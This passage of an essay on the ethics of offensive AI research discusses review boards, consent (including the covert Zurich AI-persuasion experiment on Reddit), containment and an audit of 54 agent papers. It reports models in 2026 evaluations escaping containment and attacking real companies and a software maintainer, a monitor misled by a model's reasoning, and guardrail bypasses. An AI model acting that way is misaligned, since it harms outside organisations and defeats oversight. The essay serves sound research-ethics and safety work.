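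Dirksen and colleagues proposed Federated Review Boards in 2024 as a practical way to review the ethics of a study before the researchers do the work. As the name suggests, these boards would pool reviewers from several institutions, so a small university would not need its own expert on AI agents. Similar arrangements already exist for research on people. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a university rely on another organisation's board if the two record who is responsible for what, and since January 2020 it has required most American studies that involve several institutions to use a single board. Pooling carries a particular risk for offensive AI research, because each additional person who reads an unpublished attack could leak it.

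Biology offers a stronger model, in which special committees assess "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate life sciences work that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. Happe and colleagues suggest safety levels like those of biological laboratories, and boards with a specific mandate to judge, before publication, how a new offensive system might spread. If a model can sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, for example, they say researchers should test it only in isolation and not publish it openly.

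The 2024 US policy on dual-use research concerns biology and does not require anyone to review an AI agent that attacks computers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued it in May 2024 to cover dual-use research of concern and work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Researchers check whether their project falls into a listed category, a committee at their institution assesses the risks, and the federal funder approves a plan to reduce them. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told the office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order did not itself repeal the policy, but a university that copied the 2024 text for AI would be copying a scheme that the government had already decided to rewrite. The order also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research",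 meaning certain experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, until the new policy was ready. Like the policy, it concerns biological research and does not require review of AI agents that attack computers.

The analogy with biology also has weak points. Biological policy can start from lists of pathogens and worrying experimental results, but nobody has an equivalent list for AI agents, and a team may not know what its agent can do until it runs it. Happe and colleagues add that even a minor improvement with no scientific novelty can be alarming if it makes attacks much cheaper, so a committee that looked only for breakthroughs would miss it. They also note that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, whereas anyone can start using an existing language model at little cost. A committee may therefore be less able to prevent the creation of an agent than of a pathogen, since someone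 with a laptop may build a similar agent even if the university does not.

### The cost of more review

One objection to each of these remedies is that more boards would add delay without adding competence. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite earlier work that found institutional review slow and expensive enough to hold research back, though they caution that this may not be true of all boards. Some of the researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed about conference rules feared that over-regulation would lead authors to merely comply, for example by asking language models to write their ethics sections. Delay is also especially harmful in security, because defenders wait for the results while attackers continue.

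The Minnesota case suggests that skipping early review does not always save time. The IEEE committee exchanged more than 170 recorded messages and comments about a paper it had already accepted, and kernel developers had to re-examine the university's earlier contributions. A few hours with a reviewer who understood both Linux and research on people might have led the team to use a simulated project from the start. A reviewer who understood neither would have delayed the study without changing it, so the objection that review causes delay is strongest against plans that create boards without saying where the experts will come from.

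Boards already have a way to limit delay. The federal rule allows the chair or one experienced member to approve some low-risk studies alone, though only the full board can refuse them. A board with a security specialist could handle offensive AI research in a similar way. The specialist might quickly approve a study of an agent that runs on a few isolated machines and has no planned release, but send something like the Toronto worm to the full board.

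The schedule for continuing review would also need to change. The federal rule requires review of riskier studies at least once a year, but an agent can become much more capable within that time if its makers connect it to a newer model. The rule already requires researchers to report proposed changes and wait for approval before making them, except to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. A board that reviewed offensive agents could treat switching to a new model as such a change.

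## Consent: whose agreement the research needs

People give informed consent when they agree voluntarily, know what a project involves and what its risks are, and can withdraw later without penalty. Research on offensive AI might need consent from three groups: the people an agent talks to or deceives, the owners of the systems it attacks, and members of the public whom criminals could later harm using the published results.

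One experiment can raise separate consent questions for a company, its staff and outsiders. Suppose an agent sends deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can permit the use of its mail system, but that does not mean the staff have agreed to let researchers deceive them. Neither the company nor its staff can accept a risk on behalf of strangers who may receive similar emails once the study is public.

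### Waivers, debriefing and proxies

Bailey and colleagues describe three obstacles to consent in computing research. Researchers have to work out who is at risk, find a way to reach them, and explain technical dangers in ordinary language. AI agents make the explanation harder, because the researchers may not know what the agent will do.

An ethics board can sometimes waive consent. *The Menlo Report* summarises the conditions in US rules as they stood in 2012. The research must pose no more than minimal risk to its subjects, and the waiver must not adversely affect their rights and welfare. The study must also be impracticable without the waiver, and *The Menlo Report* stresses that "impracticable" means more than difficult or inconvenient. The researchers must give subjects further information afterwards when appropriate.

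Giving people that information afterwards is called debriefing. If the study deceived them, debriefing is meant to limit the damage to their trust in researchers. A board may also require researchers to let people have their data destroyed. *The Menlo Report* describes how a researcher studying phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, might ask to skip even debriefing. The researcher might argue that learning about the deception would upset subjects more than a real attack would harm them. A board would weigh that claim against the value of the knowledge, and it should be wary of the claim because people who never learn about an experiment cannot complain about it.

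If researchers cannot reach a network's users, its owner may be able to consent for them, which is called proxy consent. In medicine, the usual proxies are parents of young children or relatives of unconscious patients, who are supposed to act in the patient's interest. A network owner has a contract with its users and may understand the risks better than they do, but it also has its own business interests. *The Menlo Report* treats such proxies as suitable for minimal-risk research and advises researchers to check whether the users' agreements with the owner allow or restrict research. It also warns that relying on willing owners may produce an unrepresentative group of subjects.

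### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The forum had 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit.

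The team described its design in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the language models saw only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's Reddit history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. A researcher reviewed every reply for harmful content.

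The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team excluded posts that later disappeared, leaving 478 for analysis. Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, replies in the forum's own style 9%, and human comments 3%. The one-point difference between personalised and generic replies is well within the margin of error, so the experiment gives little evidence that profiling people, the most intrusive part of the design, helped. The researchers could not have known this in advance.

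Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify the archive's 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, and found that the AI claimed an identity or personal experience in 43% of them. (The Decoder gives a total of 1,783 comments.) The forum's moderators reported in their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), that AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers' check for harmful content had let these comments through.

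The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The plan was one of four proposed studies and the only one with AI accounts, and the committee called it "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding.

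The draft nevertheless says that the committee approved the study. The accounts broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, and nobody told the participants about the study beforehand. According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers had originally planned arguments based on values, and switched to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The instructions for the model that profiled users, which 404 Media reprinted, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and added that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. This was presumably meant to stop the model from refusing.

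The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise publicly, investigate how the study had won approval, advise against publication, and require researchers to get moderators' permission for such experiments in future. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment, described the forum as "a decidedly human space", and said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

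The university replied that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordinating with online communities before experiments. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish.

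It remains unclear who was responsible for the experiment while it ran. The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards. If so, the committee had advised on a project that its university no longer controlled when it began.

### Would asking have spoiled the test?

The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible", and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. In their draft, they also point out that earlier persuasion experiments often used paid participants who knew researchers were observing them. These are reasonable scientific concerns. If every comment had carried an AI label, the experiment would have measured how people respond to labelled AI.

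But impracticability is only one of the conditions for waiving consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists similar conditions. The study should be low-risk, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the loss of consent. Participants should also learn about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Separately, Hurst says, researchers need permission from whoever is responsible for the community, just as they would ask a school's administration before studying its pupils.

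The researchers' defence does not explain why they didn't ask the moderators, who could have kept the secret from individual users. The Minnesota researchers who sent flawed patches to Linux could similarly have approached the project's leaders first. The moderators would have said no, which might have made the study impossible on that forum. But a refusal does not make it impracticable to seek consent. If researchers could skip asking because they expected a refusal, consent would protect only people who were going to agree anyway.

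It is less clear whether the risk was minimal. People post on r/ChangeMyView because they want counterarguments, and anyone who uses an anonymous forum may meet liars. But Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who said that the users' reactions were themselves evidence of harm. Neither Fiesler nor the university gave a measurement of that harm.

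The experiment may also have harmed the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked, in a post quoted by Retraction Watch, whether the forum could serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were arguing with people. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that rules built around individual consent can miss this kind of damage. Agreement from each person who received a reply would not have covered everyone else who read the threads. The moderators' permission would have helped address harm to the forum, but it could not have replaced debriefing the individuals, because moderators look after a forum and do not have a parent's authority over its members.

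Hurst acknowledged that she was judging in hindsight and doubted that she would have foreseen the false therapist. This is a practical problem for boards because they normally review a deception by reading its script, and an AI account has no fixed script. A board could still set limits in advance, such as a ban on claims to personal trauma or professional qualifications, and ask how the researchers will enforce them.

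### Deceiving people who have volunteered

As a compromise, some researchers ask people to consent to a study without telling them every detail. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers, with an ethics board's approval for limited deception. Emails that an AI system produced without human help persuaded 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. The models are long out of date, but the approach to consent is still useful because the volunteers had chosen to join a study and researchers could reach them afterwards.

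Later persuasion experiments work in much the same way. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people gave informed consent and then took a quiz while a human or an AI tried to influence their answers. At the end, the researchers told them who or what had been persuading them and gave them the correct answers to the factual questions, so nobody needed to leave with a false belief. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also consented, but the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. An Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK's AI Security Institute approved that study.

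*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the closest comparison with Zurich. The researchers recruited registered voters to use a chatbot the team had built, and warned them in the consent process that they might see persuasive information. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against the views of people in one group on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Ethics boards at Yale and Columbia found the study exempt.

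The covert persuasion remained largely secret, as people who received it were only slightly more likely than others to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Its effect on opinions was small, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation in the same experiment. The experiment could still detect this weak effect even though participants had agreed to the type of influence, without knowing its subject or timing.

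This weakens the claim that research on covert persuasion has to do without consent, but it does not fully refute the Zurich team. Velez and colleagues list as a limitation that their participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which could have made them more guarded. A study with a private chatbot also cannot show whether people would notice AI accounts in a public debate. Researchers could test this by inviting people to a new forum that openly allowed experiments, as a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggested. The reader doubted that enough people would come, and took that as a sign that the Zurich researchers had exploited a community other people had built. The reader seems right to me about the unfairness, but if too few people would come, the researchers might not have been able to answer their question with consent.

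### Owners of the systems

Researchers need the owner's permission before their agent breaks into a computer, and an ethics board that can waive consent from research subjects cannot waive this requirement. *The Menlo Report* warns that a researcher with a waiver could still violate privacy and trespass laws, which require the agreement of whoever owns the system or is communicating over it.

It is not always obvious whose permission counts. The people who ran the participating websites agreed to take part in Encore, the censorship-measurement project. Narayanan and Zevenbergen (2015), in *No Encore for Encore?*, report that at least 17 volunteers installed its code. These volunteers enabled 141,626 measurements over seven months, according to Lantern's summary of the results. But the measurements ran on the computers of visitors, who could discover this only by inspecting the page's source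 code, as Bit by Bit's *Encore* explains.

In Encore's favour, web pages routinely make browsers contact other sites without asking, and Encore used this feature without breaking into anything. It also offered an opt-out, according to Lantern's summary of the debate, but that is little use to people who do not know they are taking part. Website owners can decide what their pages contain, but that does not mean they can decide whether a visitor should appear to be requesting banned material, especially when the visitor, not the owner, would face the police.

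The conference programme committee that reviewed *Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) objected that most users living under censorship would be unlikely to consent, according to Lantern. It still accepted the paper, and published it with an opening statement that blamed much of the controversy on the lack of widely accepted ethical rules for measuring censorship.

Asking visitors for consent might have increased the danger to them, because anyone who knowingly agreed to request a banned page could no longer honestly deny doing so. That is a reason to choose less sensitive pages or different countries, but a poor reason to expose people to the danger without asking.

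Encore and r/ChangeMyView suggest that a proxy's consent means most when the proxy has a duty to the users, understands the experiment, and would suffer if it went wrong. The r/ChangeMyView moderators would have refused because they saw themselves as protecting their members. The website owners in Encore agreed to something that carried little risk for them.

Suppose a company rents out practice servers for people to attack, and a laboratory points its agent at one of them over the public internet. The company has agreed to attacks on that server, but not on its billing system or another customer's machine, which the agent may attack if it looks like a route to the goal. Permission for a human tester relies partly on the tester's understanding of where to stop. With an agent, the laboratory has to use containment to enforce the limits that the owner agreed to.

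Some companies run bug bounty programmes, which publicly invite people to look for flaws in their systems, often for a reward. Researchers should not assume that an invitation written for people covers an autonomous agent. It is safer to ask the company, and to tell it which machines the agent may attack, when the agent will run, whether a person approves its actions, and who can stop it. Researchers should also tell the company if the agent will send data from the company's systems to a model run by an outside company.

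Even a well-informed owner of a system cannot consent to every risk on behalf of the people who use it. A hospital might allow an agent to attack its live appointment system, but patients would suffer if the system failed. Proxy consent is suited to research with minimal risk, and such an attack could easily pose more. The hospital and the researchers could instead use a copy of the system with invented patients, so nobody would have to consent on the real patients' behalf.

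### The public

The people criminals might attack using published results cannot give informed consent in any ordinary sense. Researchers do not know who these people are, so they cannot explain the risk to them. These people also cannot withdraw, because a published method stays public. The conditions for waiving consent do not fit either, since they assume minimal risk to identifiable subjects whom researchers can inform later.

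Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person in the world a veto over security research. *The Menlo Report* similarly says that beneficial research might be impossible if researchers needed unanimous agreement from network providers. Ethical review therefore has to rely on the report's other principles. Publication must benefit society enough to justify the risk, the benefit should be distributed fairly, and the researchers should be accountable for their decision to publish.

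Fairness also depends on who receives the benefits and who bears the harms, which a simple total would miss. A bank with a large security team can use a paper on a new attack to improve its defences within days, while a small clinic may face the same attack with no staff who have read the paper. Researchers can partly correct this by publishing advice that the clinic can use, or by working with the companies that supply its software.

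The Zurich team did badly on accountability. Its members asked the moderators not to identify them, and the university declined to name them or their department, citing privacy. According to Swissinfo, the researchers feared reprisals, which is understandable given the anger. But the public cannot easily hold people responsible for a judgement about the public interest without knowing who made it.

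The best objection to this argument is that it removes consent where people most need protection. Consent exists partly to stop researchers from imposing risks on others in the name of a greater good. If researchers can weigh the benefits instead of getting consent whenever asking is impossible, those who endanger the most strangers have the least need to ask anyone. They also tend to weigh the benefits themselves, and they want to publish, so they can easily persuade themselves that the research is justified, as the Zurich researchers did when they appealed to its "high societal importance."

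One reply is that everyone imposes some risk on strangers without their agreement, for example by driving. Publication also differs from an experiment on people because a criminal has to choose to misuse the results. This reduces the researchers' responsibility but does not remove it if the misuse was easy to foresee.

The public can agree to kinds of research, even if it cannot agree to each paper. In a comment on Retraction Watch's report, the reader who suggested a new forum also drew on the philosopher Sissela Bok's discussion of policies that depend on secrecy, such as war plans. A government cannot consult citizens about a particular plan, but it can ask whether they accept secret war plans in general. Similarly, legislators, funding agencies or professional bodies could openly debate which offensive AI research is acceptable and under what safeguards. Researchers who followed the resulting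 rules would not be relying only on their own opinion.

Such rules would still be an imperfect substitute for consent. Published code crosses borders, and no government can speak for people in other countries. Some governments also want offensive tools for themselves. The Toronto team consulted Canadian authorities before publishing its worm study, but a government's advice is not the public's permission, particularly when outsiders cannot see it. If the objection means that publication always needs consent, it would rule out most security research. It is more reasonable as an argument that someone other than the researchers, preferably someone who represents the people at risk, should judge whether the benefit is worth it.

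## Harm from the experiment and harm from publication

Reviewers of an offensive AI project have to consider both harm from the experiment and harm from publication, which need different precautions. Containment addresses only harm from the experiment. Researchers can limit harm from publication only by choosing what to release and preparing defenders.

### What containment must guarantee

Containment must keep an agent away from every system whose owner has not agreed to the test, and must keep outsiders from copying the prototype. It must also alert the researchers quickly when something goes wrong and let them stop every copy of the agent. After an accident in its own tests in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

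Harm from an experiment is easier to predict with a fixed program, because the code shows how the program can reach other machines and a trial run is a good guide to the next run. Trial runs of an agent reveal less. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. If every run carried the same risk, a team that made five trial runs first would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

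An agent searching for a way to finish its task may find and use a gap in its containment, which a fixed program would do only if its makers had written it to. Evaluators often increase the danger by switching off the filters that block harmful requests in public versions of a model, because they want to measure the most it can do. The containment then also has to prevent the harm that the filters would have stopped.

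### Agents that reached outside systems

The documented cases from 2026 come from model evaluations by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. None of the three was building a prototype for publication, but a university team that connects a capable model to attack tools runs the same risk.

The largest incident affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing two models on a set of hacking problems in an environment without open internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They took control of some of its live systems between 11 and 13 July, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, and told Hugging Face the next day that its models were probably responsible.

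OpenAI had received warnings. Its technical report says that an internal team saw agents reach the internet against the rules in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. It took the service offline, added new restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Stronger technical barriers would have helped, as would a rule that testing stops after a breach until someone outside the team understands what happened.

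Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked to do and cheated. He disagreed with some headlines that said it had gone "rogue". The distinction matters little for containment, because an agent pursuing only a good test score can still break into another company.

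OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases among 141,006 test runs, and the company later found a fourth, from January. All four happened in environments built by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive had commented on the Toronto worm. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

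One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed anything.

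In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty set-up and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation as too confident, after its researchers reran parts of the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

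Clear instructions about which systems a model may attack still help. None of Anthropic's four prompts included them, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. But it still attacked sometimes, so instructions can only supplement physical and technical barriers.

In the AISI case, the evaluators had deliberately switched on internet access, as they normally did. In the worst run, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often attacked even where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models.

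AISI says that the incident caused no real-world harm, but that depends on which harms count. The maintainer was in much the same position as the Linux maintainers in the Minnesota study, which the IEEE committee faulted even though no flawed code got through. AISI is less to blame because it did not intend to deceive anyone, but the maintainer had not agreed to the test or the deception. An ethics board reviewing the plan beforehand would probably have found no human subjects in it.

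All three organisations changed their practices. AISI no longer enables internet access by default. Anthropic set conditions that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. OpenAI now puts two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk tests, so that a single failure does not let a model out. It is also building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once. An automated monitor reads the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the test. OpenAI accepted that the first of its stricter controls would slow its research.

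OpenAI says its present monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic found that monitors of this type would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. Anthropic's separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch it. A reviewer should therefore ask whether any essential safeguard relies on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

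### Unpredictable in actions, impact and users

Happe and colleagues argue more generally that agents are hard to control because they weaken three limits, making their actions, impact and users unpredictable all at once. Even the explanations a model generates for its actions may be made up afterwards. An agent's impact is open-ended because its makers give it a general goal and a range of tools instead of one attack on one target. A website could also contain hidden instructions that make a visiting agent attack someone else. New users can skip the long training in which security professionals learn the ethics of their field.

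Older tools were usually unpredictable in only one of these ways. Fuzzers, which feed software strange inputs to make it fail, may find any kind of fault, but they only list what they find, and running them takes substantial infrastructure. The scanner Nessus can have catastrophic effects on delicate power plant equipment, but few people have access to that equipment, and professional testers work under agreed rules. Metasploit gave more people access to attacks, but it offers only a curated set, and its operator picks the target. Happe and colleagues argue that in each case the remaining limits made up for the missing one.

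The comparison with Metasploit works better for accidents than for crime. An operator's control over the target protects bystanders from a careless professional, but it doesn't protect the people a criminal chooses to attack. Those people were safer mainly because each attack in the toolkit used a known flaw and stopped working once that flaw was fixed, whereas an agent can look for another flaw. An agent's unpredictable actions therefore probably contribute more to harm from publication than its open-ended impact does.

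The 2017 WannaCry worm is a harder test of the argument because its impact was open-ended without any AI, and it needed no skilled operator once it was spreading. But its actions were fixed, so a single patch was enough to keep it out. This supports the idea that a strong limit on one aspect of an attack can make up for weak limits on others.

The claim that the three kinds of unpredictability are independent is less convincing, since Happe and colleagues themselves trace the open-ended impact partly to the unpredictable actions. Good containment keeps unpredictable actions from having an open-ended impact. In a sealed laboratory, nobody knows which server an agent will attack next, but it will be one of the laboratory's own, and the researchers decide who runs the agent. All three kinds occur together only when the researchers release the agent.

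Release also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Happe and colleagues imagine a maker who builds the best available safeguards into an agent, and a user who later connects a stronger model that gets around them. They think blaming the maker is problematic if nobody could reasonably have foreseen this. That seems fair, but researchers can now foresee that models will improve, even if not how a particular safeguard will fail. So a reviewer should ask what the agent might do with a better model than the one in the paper.

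### Marginal harm

Marginal harm is the harm that publication adds to what would have happened without it. It is a better guide to whether to publish than the total harm from AI attacks, because criminals may develop the same attack without the paper. Happe and colleagues mention, for instance, that attackers used open-source agent software against Thailand's finance ministry. The case shows that attackers do use freely available agents, but not how much harm the software's release added, because they might have used something else.

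Happe and colleagues come close to the idea when they say that makers should withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier to malicious use significantly more than it helps defence. An example with invented numbers shows how such a comparison works.

Suppose a team has built an offensive agent. If the team publishes nothing, there is a 20% chance of a serious attack of the kind the agent can carry out, which would do 100 units of damage to society. The expected harm is the chance multiplied by the damage, or 20 units. Full publication helps attackers, so the chance rises to 26%, but it also lets defenders prepare, so the damage would fall to 90 units. The expected harm is then 23.4 units, so the marginal harm of publication is 3.4 units.

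The team could also publish a redacted paper that leaves out the details most useful to attackers. The chance of harm then rises to only 21% and its severity falls to 92, so the expected harm is 19.3. The marginal harm is about −0.7, which makes publishing the redacted paper slightly safer than publishing nothing.

Different assumptions change the ranking:

| Invented assumptions | Publish nothing | Redacted paper | Full publication | Least harm |
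|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20.0 | 19.3 | 23.4 | Redacted paper |
| Attackers can easily work out the missing details, so full publication also raises the chance to only 21% | 20.0 | 19.3 | 18.9 | Full publication |
| Defenders can do little with the information, so the cost falls to only 99 (redacted) or 98 (full) | 20.0 | 20.8 | 25.5 | Publish nothing |

Small errors in the estimated chance of an attack can change which option does less harm. With the original costs, full publication does less harm than silence only if it raises that chance to less than 22.2%. For the redacted paper the threshold is 21.7%, less than a percentage point above the original estimate. Nobody can forecast attacks that precisely, so the decision cannot rest on the calculation, which is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. For example, the Toronto team believed that criminals were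 probably already working on similar worms. That belief bears only on the chance of an attack, so someone who shared it could still doubt that hospitals or small firms would use the warning to reduce the damage.

The risk added by publication also changes over time. Happe and colleagues note that researchers have often defended their prototypes as too weak for real attacks, and that recent models have undermined this defence. An agent that adds almost no risk when it is published may add more once people connect it to a newer model. If criminals would have built the same thing a year later, publication mostly brings the harm forward by a year, which still matters if defenders needed that year to prepare.

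### Who bears the risk and who gains

Expected harm adds everyone's losses together, so it does not show who suffers them. Stakeholder analysis can help identify those people. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who take part in the research or interact with it, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by its consequences later. The people who maintain the software under study, for example, are direct stakeholders.

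Researchers should draw up the list as soon as they have a research goal, and revise it when they have chosen their methods, since a new method can put new people at risk. They then work out how the study could help or harm each group and adjust the design or the publication plan. To help them start, Davis and colleagues list 13 common groups, including system operators, vulnerable people such as activists and children, and the researchers themselves, who may face legal trouble.

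In one worked example, Davis and colleagues consider a tool that finds flaws in the software connecting small devices to networks. The direct stakeholders are the software's maintainers, the research team, and adversaries who might use the tool. Device manufacturers, their customers and the wider public are indirect stakeholders. Davis and colleagues warn that criminals might exploit the flaws before anyone repairs them, or use the tool to find flaws in other software. For an offensive agent, the second risk is probably larger, because maintainers can repair a flaw but cannot withdraw a tool that criminals have already downloaded.

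Davis and colleagues offer listing stakeholders only as a first step, before any weighing of harms and benefits, and a list includes only the people the researchers think of. Once AISI gave a model open internet access, anyone the model could contact became a stakeholder. A list that broad would be no use for planning, but trying to write it might have prompted someone to ask whether the test needed the internet.

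AI companies test dangerous abilities partly to make their products safer, which benefits the public as well as the companies, but in the 2026 incidents the damage fell unfairly on organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. According to Happe and colleagues, Hugging Face first wanted to investigate the break-in with Anthropic's Opus, but the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked this, and Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders, which is reasonable compensation but came after the emergency.

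The benefits of offensive AI also depend on how many staff a defender has. Happe and colleagues compare two software projects, though both cases concern AI tools in general, not published prototypes. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in Firefox for April 2026, against a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, and credited Claude Mythos Preview with 271 fixes in one release. AI tools burdened the maintainers of cURL, a networking tool that billions of devices use. In 2025, AI-generated reports of imaginary flaws helped cut the share of valid reports from about 15% to 5%, while the total number of reports reached a record. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in early 2026. The reports have since become much better, but reading them still takes hours every day.

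Happe and colleagues therefore want policymakers to give open-source maintainers money and practical help. They also worry that if agents take over the simple tasks on which beginners in security learn, there may be fewer experts later. Most of the papers in the audit below justify their agents by the shortage of human testers, which the loss of these tasks could eventually worsen. New forms of training could prevent this, but the risk makes future security professionals stakeholders too.

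### What 54 papers report

Happe and Cito audited how far researchers discuss these harms in print. They searched the publications database Scopus on 8 June 2026 and kept 35 of 215 papers. Ten days later they searched work that cited two early papers in the field and added 19 of 186 candidates. Every paper had to present a prototype that met their definition and report tests of it. They excluded programs that only solve isolated hacking puzzles. The selected papers date from 2023 to 2026 and include preprints.

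Happe and Cito derived ten of their eleven dimensions from both the Menlo Report and the 2026 rules of security conferences, and added the eleventh themselves, on future models. Happe did the first coding and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then coded the papers separately, and both authors reviewed every disagreement.

| Dimension | What the 54 papers report |
|---|---|
| Ethics section | 20 have a titled section; 17 discuss ethics elsewhere |
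| Stakeholders and benefits | All name at least one stakeholder who benefits; 30 name two or more |
| Harms and benefits | 24 mention both; 4 weigh them and state a decision |
| Dual use | 31 (57%) recognise it; 19 of these give a concrete example or impact |
| Future models | 9 discuss them; 2 of these say that better models also increase the potential for abuse |
| Protection of the experiment | 49 (91%) describe at least one measure; 18 describe more than one |
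| Ethics review | 9 may have needed one but mention none; 1 describes an ethical screening |
| Disclosure of new software flaws | 1 found new flaws and told the makers |
| Disclosure of guardrail bypasses | 9 bypassed guardrails, and none reports telling the model's provider; 3 others chose models with weaker guardrails |
| Release | 21 published code; 6 published only prompts; 4 withheld or restricted code for security; 23 do not say |
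| Advice for defenders | 17 give some; 4 of these give advice specific to AI attackers |

A guardrail bypass gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Three papers reported contacting model providers about dangerous abilities, but not about a bypass. Happe and Cito think researchers now see bypasses as a routine step rather than a discovery worth reporting.

Their main finding is that 57% of the papers recognise dual use, but only 15% (eight papers) report a concrete countermeasure. Countermeasures included disclosing a flaw or bypass, restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Of the 31 papers that recognise dual use, 24 report no such countermeasure.

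The ratio of about four to one is somewhat harsh, because it compares any mention of dual use with only the most specific countermeasures. If general security advice also counts as a countermeasure, 17 papers offer one and the ratio falls to about two to one. The ratio is also about two to one if both standards are strict, since 19 papers give a concrete dual-use example or impact and eight report a concrete countermeasure. All of these counts show a gap, but its size depends on the definitions. The audit also does not establish that recognising a danger leads researchers to act on it. Papers that mentioned dual use reported concrete countermeasures more often than the others (23% against 4%), but with so few papers the difference could be due to chance.

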